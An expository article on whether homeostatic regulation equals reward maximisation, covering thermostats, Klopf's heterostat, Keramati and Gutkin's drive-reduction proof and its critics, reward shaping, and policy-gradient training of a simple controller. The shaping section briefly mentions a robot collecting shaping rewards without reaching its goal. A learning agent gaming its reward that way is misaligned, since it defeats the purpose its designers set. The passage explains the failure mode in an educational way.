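# Reward maximisation and homeostatic control: when keeping to a target is the same as climbing a reward signal

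## Feedback control, reinforcement learning and the question between them

Homeostatic control and reward maximisation are two ways of describing behaviour that serves a goal. A system under homeostatic control acts to keep some quantity close to a fixed value, as the human body keeps its temperature near 37 °C. A reward-maximising system acts to get the highest total score it can. Physiologists and control engineers mostly use the first description, and the second belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning with roots in the psychology of animal learning.

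The same machine can be described as keeping to a target and as maximising a reward. A robot that balances a pole holds the pole's angle near zero, and it may have learned to do so by increasing a score. Whether the two descriptions are equivalent, so that a thermostat also climbs a reward signal, depends on what "equivalent" means and on how each kind of system works.

### The thermostat

A household thermostat has a sensor that reads the room's temperature and a setpoint, the temperature at which the room should stay. The deviation is the reading minus the setpoint. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the sensor reads 17 °C, the deviation is −3 °C and the thermostat turns the boiler on. The room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats with a smaller deviation. Engineers call this negative feedback because the thermostat's action opposes the deviation. A regulator is any system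 whose actions counteract deviations from a setpoint.

The simplest thermostats use only the sign of the deviation. A finer regulator acts in proportion to its size. Suppose a unit that can both heat and cool removes a fraction k of the deviation every minute, and ignore the heat that leaks through the walls. Writing e for the deviation,

e(next minute) = (1 − k) × e(now).

With k = 0.5, a deviation of −3 °C becomes −1.5, then −0.75, and is soon too small to feel. With k = 2.5, the unit overshoots, so −3 becomes +4.5, then −6.75, and the room swings further from 20 °C every minute. The loop fails even though the setpoint is right and every push is in the right direction. Engineers call such a loop unstable, and much of their work on regulators aims to prevent this.

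A feedback loop that controls a house's temperature needs someone to choose the target, here 20 degrees. It can work without a record of the previous day, a model of the house or a weather forecast.

Physiologists describe living bodies in much the same terms. The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps its internal variables within narrow bounds. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as negative feedback, in which compensating reactions bring a critical variable back when it leaves the range that keeps the animal alive.

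### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning starts from a different kind of signal. In the standard textbook account, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent, the part that learns and decides, interacts with an environment in time steps. At each step the agent observes a state, whatever information it has about its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes. A policy can be a lookup table or a long computation, and it may choose at random with set probabilities.

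The quantity to maximise is the return, which adds up rewards over time and usually gives later ones less weight:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite. Most environments involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes.

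The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and it can differ sharply from the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an office robot that collects empty cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, 0 for a trip to the charger, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Recharging earns no reward itself, but it lets the robot collect many more cans afterwards. If searching is risky enough on a low battery and yields enough reward on a full one, the best policy is to recharge when the battery is low. The robot would then appear to regulate its charge level, though nobody gave it a setpoint for charge.

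Sutton and Barto propose the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one received number. Taken literally, this covers the thermostat too. But it is a hypothesis, and Barto points out that the mathematics takes the reward signal as given, without explaining where it comes from. He also warns that the agent is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal. Everything else counts as its environment, including the parts of the nervous system that produce the reward signal. On this view, an animal's blood sugar is part of the environment that the agent has to control.

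A reward carries less information than a deviation from a target. The sign of a deviation, such as −3 °C, shows which way a thermostat should change the temperature, whereas a reward only grades what has already happened. In Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto compares reward to the score on a film-rating website, which does not indicate what the film should have been or what would have improved it. A film-maker who wants higher scores has to try different films and see how they score. Unlike a thermostat, a reinforcement learner therefore needs to explore, occasionally trying actions that do not look best at the moment.

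Pole-balancing is a regulation task that a controller can learn either from a teacher or from a failure signal alone. A cart runs on a short track with a pole hinged to it, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. According to Sutton and Barto's history, Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained a controller in 1964 with a teacher that could already balance the pole. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers gave their program, BOXES, only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track, so it had to learn by trial which pushes kept the pole up. The signal treated a pole leaning within the permitted angle the same as one standing straight, so it did not specify the vertical as a setpoint.

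### Following a reference or extremising a quantity

By the early 1990s the founders of reinforcement learning wanted control engineers to take notice of it, and they had to say where it fitted within control theory. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) sorts control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking problems, the controlled system has to match a reference, which may be a fixed level such as 20 °C or a changing trajectory such as the planned path of a robot arm. The key issue is stability. In optimal control problems, where the key issue is optimisation under constraints, the controller has to extremise a functional. This means making a number computed from the whole course of the system's behaviour as large or as small as possible. An example is the total fuel an aircraft burns during a flight.

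Regulation and tracking had received more attention, and Sutton and colleagues conceded that there were good reasons for this, because such problems are easier to analyse and compute and, for many applications, yield more reliable controllers. But they objected that tracking requires a known reference, and finding the reference is often the hard part. An engineer who wants a robot to walk on two legs may not know what path each limb should follow, but can still say that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and not damage itself. Operators of chemical plants likewise ask for the highest yield or the lowest energy use. Sutton and colleagues added that one usually can't plan the trajectory first and track it afterwards, and that ideally one optimises both together. The later textbook gives the example of a refinery controller that trades off yield, cost and quality without sticking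 strictly to the set points its engineers first suggested.

Sutton, Barto and Williams classed reinforcement learning as a direct adaptive method of optimal control. "Adaptive" means that the controller adjusts itself because nobody has an accurate model of the system, and "direct" means that it does so without first building one. Their main example was Chris Watkins's Q-learning, which uses no reference value or trajectory. For each state and action, the program stores an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then acts optimally. After every step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ, the discount factor, times the highest estimate for the new state. Watkins proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate.

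The two classes overlap, however. Sutton and colleagues defined optimal control by a functional "not necessarily defined in terms of a reference", which allows for functionals that are. The sum of squared deviations from 20 °C over a day is one such functional. Minimising it is an optimal control problem, and also seems to be what one wants from a heating system. The classes differ in whether the designer has to supply a value to hold or a way of scoring whole histories.

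### Klopf's heterostat

The opposition between keeping to a target and maximising was in reinforcement learning from the start, and in a much more combative form. It came from A. Harry Klopf, a U.S. Air Force researcher, whose *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972) attacked the view that homeostasis is the goal of all animal behaviour. Klopf traced that view from the physiologist Claude Bernard through Cannon to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who had concluded that homeostasis is the goal of most, perhaps all, of what a normal adult does.

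Klopf answered, "Animals are not homeostats, they are heterostats." He defined a homeostat as a system that uses feedback to seek or maintain homeostasis, and a heterostat as one that uses it to seek or maintain heterostasis, the condition in which some internal variable is at its maximum. A system that seeks both takes its name from its primary goal. Klopf added that the variable's upper limit shifts as circumstances change, so even a system that stayed at its maximum would not be in a steady state, and that living things rarely or never reach that maximum.

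Klopf proposed that each neuron maximises the depolarisation of its membrane, which brings it closer to firing, minus hyperpolarisation, which moves it further away. He treated depolarisation as the neuron's pleasure and hyperpolarisation as its pain. In his model, a neuron that has just fired strengthens its recently active excitatory synapses if further depolarisation follows within a second or so, and its recently active inhibitory synapses if hyperpolarisation follows. Over time, the cell becomes more likely to fire in situations where firing has been followed by further depolarisation.

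Klopf reached this idea by starting with an analogy between brains and societies, then applying to neurons Aristotle's view that people aim at happiness. He admitted that the reasoning was not rigorous, but said he pursued it because it seemed to explain known experiments on conditioning and on the electrical polarisation of brain tissue. Fitting existing results is weak evidence that animals are fundamentally maximisers, particularly since Klopf also held that they spend much of their time and energy on homeostasis. He explained this by treating homeostasis as a subgoal that an animal must achieve to get near its maximum. The can-collecting robot and its battery fit that pattern well.

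In Klopf's theory, the limbic system and hypothalamus send excitation or inhibition to the brain's command centre, depending on whether its decisions are leading towards homeostasis or away from it. Part of what the animal maximises is therefore a signal about deviations. This is close to a drive-reduction reward, which an agent receives for each fall in its distance from the setpoint, so the contrast between homeostat and heterostat is much less sharp than the slogan suggests.

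Klopf expanded the theory in a 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*, but the theory had its main effect earlier, through a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to test whether his ideas had scientific merit. Klopf helped secure Air Force money for the project. Andrew Barto joined it in 1977, and Richard Sutton, who had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, joined soon after as a graduate student. Barto reports in Communications of the ACM that not all of the theory withstood their examination. They kept the idea of a learner that maximises the sum of its rewards over time, whereas most machine learning of the day drove errors to zero. Sutton and Barto dedicated their textbook to Klopf, and its preface repeats his view that maximising systems are qualitatively different from equilibrium-seeking systems.

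Barto still holds a version of this view. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a joint interview with Sutton in Communications of the ACM, he says that intelligence is not about keeping things the same, and recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that homeostatic systems are really good at doing nothing. This is fair to a thermostat in a room at 20 °C, but less fair to an animal in a dry country, which may have to walk for hours to maintain its water balance.

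### Does the sign matter?

In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) defend a saying attributed to Klopf, that reinforcement learning is about maximisation and other kinds of learning are about minimisation. They grant that this may sound vacuous, since minimising a cost is the same problem as maximising its negative. But they argue that minimising a cost that can never fall below zero suggests a definite finished state, where the cost is zero, while maximising an open-ended reward suggests no such state and doesn't require anyone to know in advance how well the agent could do.

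This is partly right, but the difference depends mostly on the particular score, not on maximising. An agent that maximises the negative of a cost also has a finished state, because that score has a ceiling at zero. Nor does a ceiling determine how the agent will behave. Sutton and Barto give two ways of scoring the pole-balancing task. One gives +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, without discounting, so balancing for ever would earn an infinite return. The other gives −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise, with discounting, so the return can never rise above zero. Both returns are highest when the pole stays up for as long as possible.

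In *Aligning Homeostatic and Heterostatic Perspectives*, Pilarski (2014) commented on work by Bernd Porr and Paolo Di Prodi, whose simulated robots learned from an error signal, the difference between two sensors' readings. The robots' stated task was to restore a desired state, but Pilarski observed that one could just as well call the error signal a reward. He sketched an experiment in which a reinforcement learner receives a negative reward proportional to its sensors' divergence from their set points. He expected that similar behaviour might emerge, but said that someone should test it. He also doubted that aligning the two viewpoints would be useful as a default way of thinking. This caution is sensible, because renaming a signal does not show that the two systems use it in the same way.

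### Three claims in one sentence

Gradient ascent means repeatedly taking small steps in the direction in which a function rises fastest. Someone who says that a regulator "does gradient ascent on reward" could mean any of three things.

1. **The system's motion climbs a reward function over states.** Draw a curve that gives every room temperature a reward, with its peak at 20 °C. The claim is that the temperature itself moves uphill on this curve from moment to moment, and by the steepest route if there are several variables. Nothing has to learn anything.
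2. **Learning climbs the expected return over policy parameters.** Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a policy, such as k in the heating unit. Each setting θ of the parameters has an expected return J(θ), and learning follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. The climb runs through possible controllers over many trials, and the temperature may do all sorts of things in the meantime.
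3. **The finished behaviour is optimal for some reward.** This involves no climbing. It asserts that there is a reward function under which no other policy would have a higher expected return, however the regulator came by its policy.

Each of these claims depends on different facts. Take the heating unit with k = 0.5. With a thermometer and a clock, one can record how the temperature moves and then ask whether that motion is the steepest climb up some curve. Temperature readings can't settle the claim about learning, which depends on how k came to be 0.5. A program may have found the value by trial and error, or an engineer may have typed it in. To test the claim about optimality, one has to name a reward and a discount factor, then compare the unit with every other way of running the heating, including ways nobody has built. The answers differ from claim to claim, and the answer for a single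 claim can differ between regulators.

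## Building a reward from the distance to a target

The easiest way to show that a regulator's behaviour is optimal for some reward is to choose the reward oneself. An obvious choice is to reward the agent for getting closer to its setpoint. The theoretical neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used such a reward in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and, at greater length, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from the setpoint.

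Reinforcement learning and models of homeostasis each lacked something the other might supply. Barto pointed out that reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Models of homeostasis explain why a hungry animal should eat, but they treat "go eat" as a single corrective action, when the animal has to find food in an uncertain world. Keramati and Gutkin joined the two using the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 drive-reduction theory, which held that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need.

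### From internal state to reward

The construction starts with the internal state H, a list of the body's regulated variables, such as its temperature, glucose and water. The setpoint H* lists the ideal value of each. The drive D then compresses all the deviations into one non-negative number:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of the first variable, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m are constants that determine the function's shape. With n = m = 2, the drive is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the setpoint. An animal short of 3 units of food and 4 units of water then has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5.

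An outcome such as a meal shifts the internal state by some amount K. Its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If the animal eats 3 units of food, its drive falls from 5 to 4 and it gets a reward of 1. If it eats 6 units, it goes from 3 units under the target to 3 units over, so its drive is still 5 and the meal gives no reward. A meal of more than 6 units is a punishment. Several earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that, for small outcomes, their reward is roughly a product of this kind, the size of the outcome times the slope of the drive. The models differ for large outcomes, because the product in the earlier models keeps growing with the size of the meal.

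This reward depends on the animal's condition as well as on the food. If a learner observed only the outside world, its reward for the same pellet could be high one hour and low the next, and nothing it observed would explain the change. Keramati and Gutkin therefore include the animal's internal condition in the state that the policy depends on. Standard learning algorithms then apply, but the agent has many more states to learn about, which they concede can make learning impractical.

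### What the exponents do

Keramati and Gutkin wanted the drive function to reproduce four patterns they saw in animal behaviour. A larger meal should be more rewarding, and the same meal should be more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Thirst should make food less rewarding, and the animal should prefer a guaranteed meal to a gamble with the same average amount of food. Their papers give different accounts of which exponents produce these effects, so the conditions are worth deriving.

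The first pattern holds for any positive exponents, as long as the meal doesn't overshoot the setpoint. The second depends on the exponents. If an animal has a single need and is x units below its setpoint, its drive is x^(n/m), and one unit of food gives a reward of x^(n/m) − (x − 1)^(n/m). This reward grows with x only if n is greater than m. If n = m, it is 1 however hungry the animal is.

The effect of an irrelevant need depends on m. Let S be the sum inside the brackets before a meal and S′ the smaller sum after it, so that the reward is S^(1/m) − S′^(1/m). Extra thirst adds the same amount to S and S′. But when m is greater than 1, the m-th root rises more slowly as the sum grows, so the added thirst raises the first term less than the second, and the reward for food falls. With the Euclidean drive, a meal that makes up a deficit of 3 units earns a reward of 3 if the animal isn't thirsty,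 since the drive falls from 3 to 0. If the animal is also short of 4 units of water, the drive falls only from 5 to 4 and the same meal earns 1. When m = 1, the reward is S − S′, so the added thirst cancels out and doesn't change the value of food.

Risk aversion requires each extra unit in a meal to add less reward than the one before. For a single need, this again means that n must exceed m. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of a single need is x². An animal 4 units short then gets a reward of 16 − 4 = 12 from a certain meal of 2 units. A coin toss between nothing and 4 units gives it a reward of 0 or 16, which averages 8.

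All four patterns therefore hold when n > m > 1, the condition in the 2014 paper. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the same condition with the letters swapped. The 2011 paper instead requires m > n > 2, which makes food worth less to a hungrier animal when only one need is out of balance. With n = 3 and m = 4, for example, a unit of food is worth 0.43 to an animal 10 units short and 0.68 to one 2 units short.

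The 2014 paper has two slips. It describes m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but with those exponents the drive is the sum of the absolute deviations, which would be 7 for the hungry and thirsty animal. The two measures agree only when there is a single variable. The paper also gives the effect of an irrelevant need a positive sign, although its text calls the effect inhibitory. The 2011 paper has the correct, negative sign. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) derives the same sign for a Euclidean drive when the animal is below its setpoint for food.

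None of this affects the main result, because the proof doesn't depend on the exponents.

### Why the two goals coincide

Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, is subtracted in the first bracket and comes back in the second multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

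G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change the drive it starts with, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the return is highest when the discounted sum of later drives in the last bracket is lowest. A policy therefore maximises discounted drive-reduction reward exactly when it minimises discounted deviation. Since the identity holds for every possible path, it also holds for averages over paths when the environment involves chance.

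Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 4 and can reach its setpoint by two routes. One goes straight there, and the other first takes the agent further away.

| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at each step | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 6, 2, 0 |
| Drive-reduction rewards | 2, 2, 0 | −2, 4, 2 |
| Discounted sum of later drives, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Return, γ = 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.22 |
| Return without discounting | 4 | 4 |
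| Sum of level rewards without discounting | −2 | −8 |

For the detour, the return is −2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.22, which equals 4 − 0.1 × 7.8, as the identity requires. The factor 1 − γ also shrinks the difference between good and bad policies as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the return is 3.98 for the direct path and only slightly lower, 3.92, for the detour.

Keramati and Gutkin prove the identity for paths that end at the setpoint. It also holds for paths that never end if the drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks distant terms towards zero. It can fail when an episode stops at a fixed time before the deviation reaches zero. Compare the drive paths 4, 0, 2 and 4, 1.5, 1, both cut off after two steps, again with γ = 0.9. The first has the lower discounted sum of later drives, 1.8 against 2.4, but it also has the lower return, 2.2 against 2.95. The final drive has the same weight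 in the return as if the agent stayed at that drive for ever, which gives the agent a stronger incentive to finish near the setpoint.

The identity also does not guarantee that the best policy reaches the setpoint. It only ranks policies by their discounted deviation from the setpoint, and heavy discounting can favour a policy that fails to stay there.

### What happens without discounting

With γ = 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero, so the later drives drop out of the formula. Each step adds back in full the drive that the previous step subtracted, so the sum of rewards is the first drive minus the last. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers gets the same total reward as one that ate on time.

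Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to maintain internal stability, and offer this as an explanation of why they discount. The conclusion holds for drive-reduction reward but not for regulation in general. A level reward equals minus the current drive at every step, which is close to the experiment that Pilarski sketched. It separates the two paths without discounting (last row of the table), because every step away from the setpoint adds a penalty that later rewards can't offset. For a task that never ends, the undiscounted sum may be infinite, but one can compare policies by their average drive per step.

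Keramati and Gutkin blur this difference when they illustrate the point. They imagine a walker who is dropped on a hillside, is picked up an hour later, and wants to minimise height summed over the walk. If early heights count for more, the walker should go down at once and stay in the valley for as long as possible. If all heights count equally, they say, the sum depends only on the drop-off and pick-up points, because any climb can be offset by a descent. But summed height, which corresponds to a level cost, also depends on the route, because an hour in the valley always gives a lower total than an hour on the summit. The sum of the climbs and descents, which correspond to drive-reduction rewards, does depend only on the two end points.

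They add that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward after t steps is 1/(1 + t). Any steady decline in the weights makes the path matter, but the exact equivalence requires exponential discounting, the kind with a constant γ. Under hyperbolic weights, a path that deviates more can have a higher return. For example, the drive path 4, 1, 0, 0 has a discounted sum of later drives of 1 and a return of 3.5, while the path 4, 0, 2.5, 0 has a sum of 1.25 and a return of about 3.58.

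### A shaping term and a small level reward

A result from machine learning explains why drive-reduction reward depends so heavily on discounting. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, for example by paying a robot for each step towards a distant goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong when the robot finds a way to collect the extra payments without reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to s′ pays

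F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms in the discounted sum of these extra rewards cancel as before. Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at equal weight, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the potential is bounded, shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state. Individual steps around a loop may still earn positive extra rewards, but no policy can raise its total by going round. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the starting state is random, the constant is an average over starting states. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, no other extra reward of this kind is guaranteed to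 preserve the optimal policies.

Now let the potential be minus the drive, so that the setpoint has the highest potential. The shaping payment becomes D − γD′, where D′ is the drive after the step. Drive-reduction reward is D − D′, and simple algebra splits it in two:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is pure shaping, and the second is a level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. On the first step of the detour, where the drive rises from 4 to 6, the first part contributes −1.4 and the second −0.6 to the total reward of −2. Over a whole path, the shaping rewards add up to D₀ for every policy, so any difference between policies comes from the second part. At γ = 1 the second part disappears, so the reward can't favour one policy over another.

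Maximising the drive-reduction reward is thus equivalent to regulation because it gives the same best policies as a reward of minus the drive at every step, which directly favours keeping the drive low. This guarantee has the same limit as the identity. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that it covers tasks that run for ever or finish in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. It doesn't cover every episode that a timer cuts short.

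The shaping part doesn't change the best policy, but it can affect how easily an agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. A learner given drive-reduction reward therefore learns like one that receives only the small level reward but initially estimates each state's value as minus its drive. It starts by assuming that being far from the setpoint is bad, which is usually a useful hint. This may partly explain why *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) found that the difference in drive worked best among several homeostatic rewards for training simulated agents.

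### The same result in continuous time

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, time passes in equal steps and the internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon and colleagues point out that such an agent could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing forever. Because a real body constantly uses water and energy, their model lets the internal state drift continuously, so the agent has to keep acting to keep that state steady. Their model also discounts rewards by elapsed time, while γ in the original model applies the same discount to each action however long it takes.

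The reward at each moment is now the rate at which the drive falls, r(t) = −dD/dt. Let V be the total discounted reward from time 0 onwards and J the total discounted drive:

V = ∫ γᵗ r(t) dt and J = ∫ γᵗ D(t) dt

Integration by parts then gives

V = D(0) + ln(γ) J

The natural logarithm of γ is negative when γ is between 0 and 1, so maximising V again minimises J. For γ = 0.9, the logarithm is −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the version with steps. The lemma requires the internal state to remain bounded but not to end at the setpoint, so it can apply to a body whose internal state keeps drifting.

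Laurencon and colleagues then make little use of the reward in their learning algorithm. Their agent learns to estimate J, the discounted future drive, and picks actions that keep it low. They use the drive because the equation for the best policy then has one fewer derivative. When the two goals are equivalent, an engineer can work with whichever is more convenient.

### Objections to the proof

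The journal eLife rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, invited a new submission after they appealed, and published the reviews with their replies. The first reviewer wrote as the originator of the free energy principle, so he must be the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He found it "a little self-evident" that one can apply optimal control to homeostasis, and thought the deeper challenge was to explain why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control.

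Reviewers of the revised version disagreed about how much the proof established. One called the link to discounted reward "an important and non-trivial result", and supplied the first version of the hill walk. Another objected that Keramati and Gutkin had assumed what they claimed to prove by defining drive as distance from the setpoint and reward as a fall in drive. This reviewer added that the model doesn't cover sexual rewards, so the result can hold only within the theory. Keramati and Gutkin accepted this and added the words "Within this framework" to the claim in their abstract.

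The objection is right that the agent regulates its body only because Keramati and Gutkin put the lowest point of the drive, D, at the body's setpoint. The identity holds for any bounded function of the state, with or without a setpoint. If the drive is replaced with minus a person's wealth, the same algebra shows that maximising discounted gains in wealth also maximises discounted wealth, which nobody would call homeostasis. But the result is still informative, because it was not obvious in advance that an agent that responds only to changes in the drive would also keep the drive low. Without discounting, it has no reason to.

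The first reviewer also questioned the claim about discounting, because in standard reinforcement learning the path matters even without it. This is correct for level rewards. Another reviewer thought the problem that discounting was meant to solve arises only inside the formalism. Discounting is used there to make it unattractive for body temperature to rise to 45 °C and then return to 37 °C, but an animal that reaches 45 °C never returns. The reviewer suggested that the difficulty of predicting the distant future is a more plausible explanation.

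Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation of discounting, though they said they had found no other formal one. They also added a simulation to show that an agent can learn to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. The agent starts 30 units from its setpoint with no prior knowledge and moves one unit at a time in either direction. It rarely gets far before learning that steps away from the setpoint are punished, because a long run of steps in one direction is improbable. In a million trials it never went beyond 40 units. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61.

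This answers only part of the objection. No state in the simulation is lethal, so the agents would be safe only if lethal states lay outside the range they visit. Keramati and Gutkin also report that the agents stay within bounds at any discount factor, with separate runs at 0 and at 1, so discounting isn't what keeps them away from extremes in these runs.

The free choice of n and m also drew criticism. The first reviewer argued that such ad hoc parameters undermine any claim about what an animal ought to do, since a different pair of exponents gives a different optimum. In a preprint, Oliver Hulme and colleagues argued more generally that applications of control theory and reinforcement learning to homeostasis rest on implausible assumptions, including circular definitions and "unprincipled drive functions". The free choice of drive function is a more serious problem than the alleged circularity.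 The proof works for every drive function, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice matters when two needs compete, because the exponents determine whether an animal that is both hungry and thirsty should look for food or water first.

One answer is to derive the drive's shape from an animal's chance of survival. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the published review *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019) argues that the drive function's properties are compatible with survival probability curves. For example, suppose an animal in internal state H survives the next hour with probability p(H), and let the drive be −ln p(H), minus its value at the setpoint so that the drive there is zero. The chance of surviving a day is the product of the hourly probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the path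 with the lowest total drive over the day also gives the animal the best chance of surviving it. Biologists could in principle measure p(H), so n and m would no longer be free parameters. At 45 °C the survival probability would be zero and the drive infinite, so a level reward would rule out that temperature without any discounting.

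## Learning a regulator by gradient ascent on the return

Drive-reduction reward and level reward both determine which policies are best, but a learner still has to find one of those policies. One way is to move the policy's parameters along the policy gradient. "Gradient ascent on reward" can then literally describe how the regulator is trained, but many reinforcement learners don't climb a gradient even during training.

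### A regulator with one adjustable number

Take a variable x whose setpoint is 0, so that x is also the deviation. At each step, a controller adds a correction u in proportion to x:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k x(t)

Each step multiplies the deviation x by 1 − k, as in the heating unit that removes a fraction k of it every minute. Suppose the reward at each step is −(x² + u²), where x² penalises the deviation and u² penalises the effort of correcting it. This is a level reward with an added penalty for effort.

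Start at x = 1 and leave out discounting. A step costs (1 + k²)x², and x² shrinks by a factor of (1 − k)² from one step to the next, so the total cost is a geometric series:

C(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

This holds for k between 0 and 2. At any other k the deviation never dies away and the total is infinite. The return is −C(k), so climbing the return means descending the cost, and the slope of the cost is

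C′(k) = 2(k² + k − 1)/(2k − k²)²

At k = 0.3 the cost is 2.14 and the slope is −4.69. A gradient step of size 0.05 raises k by 0.05 × 4.69, to about 0.53, and lowers the cost to 1.64. The next two steps take k to 0.56 and 0.58, and after ten steps it is 0.615. The slope is zero at k = 0.618, where the cost reaches its minimum of 1.618. Training has produced a proportional feedback controller that corrects 61.8% of the deviation at every step. Setting k = 1 would correct the whole deviation at once, but the penalty on effort would raise the cost to 2.

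Training raises k from 0.3 towards 0.618, while x falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 during a single run at k = 0.3. The slope of −4.69 is the change in total cost per unit of k, so it gives no direction for x.

The slope also depends on how the programmer writes the controller. If the program stores a number w and uses k = w², then w is 0.548 at k = 0.3, and a gradient step on w with the same step size takes k to 0.65 instead of 0.53. The controller and the cost are unchanged, but learning follows a different path. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) works out this effect for a small neural network that controls a one-variable system like this one. Training the network's weights changes its effective gains (the equivalents of k) along a different path from training the gains directly. Training still reaches the best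 gains with high probability if the network is wide enough, it starts as a working controller, and the initial weights and step sizes are suitable.

### Finding the slope by trial

The formula for C′(k) requires knowledge of the system, but a learner without that knowledge can estimate the slope from experience. The crudest way is to run the controller at k = 0.25 and again at k = 0.35. The costs are 2.43 and 1.94, which gives a slope of about −4.85, close to the true −4.69.

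The more common way is to vary the actions. The policy draws u at random from a bell curve centred on −kx, and learning repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate each action's advantage, which is the return that followed it minus the return the policy would get on average from that state.
3. Shift the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

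For an undiscounted return, the average shift follows the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(xₜ, uₜ) ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ) ]

J is the expected return, θ stands for the parameters (here just k), A is the advantage and π(u | x) is the probability density of action u in state x. E is an average over runs, and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. The formula contains no slope with respect to x.

At x = 1 and k = 0.3, the usual action is −0.3. If the random draw gives −0.5 and the controller then follows its usual rule without noise, the first step incurs a penalty of 1.25 and the rest of the run, from x = 0.5, adds 0.53. The total penalty is 1.78 against the usual 2.14, so the action has an advantage of about 0.35. A larger k would make −0.5 more likely, so the update raises k. A draw of −0.1 gives a total penalty of 2.74, which is worse than usual. A larger k would make −0.1 less likely, so the update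 again raises k. The direction of the update comes from comparing the total penalties of actions that differed by chance.

Learning a regulator this way can be slow. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, trained a neural network to hold the water level in the lower of two stacked tanks by setting a pump's voltage. The reward was minus the distance from the setpoint, and the algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. They report that standard methods can take a long time to learn this task and sometimes fail completely. They attribute this to the untrained network not reacting to the setpoint, so that the water rarely reaches the range of levels the network has to learn about.

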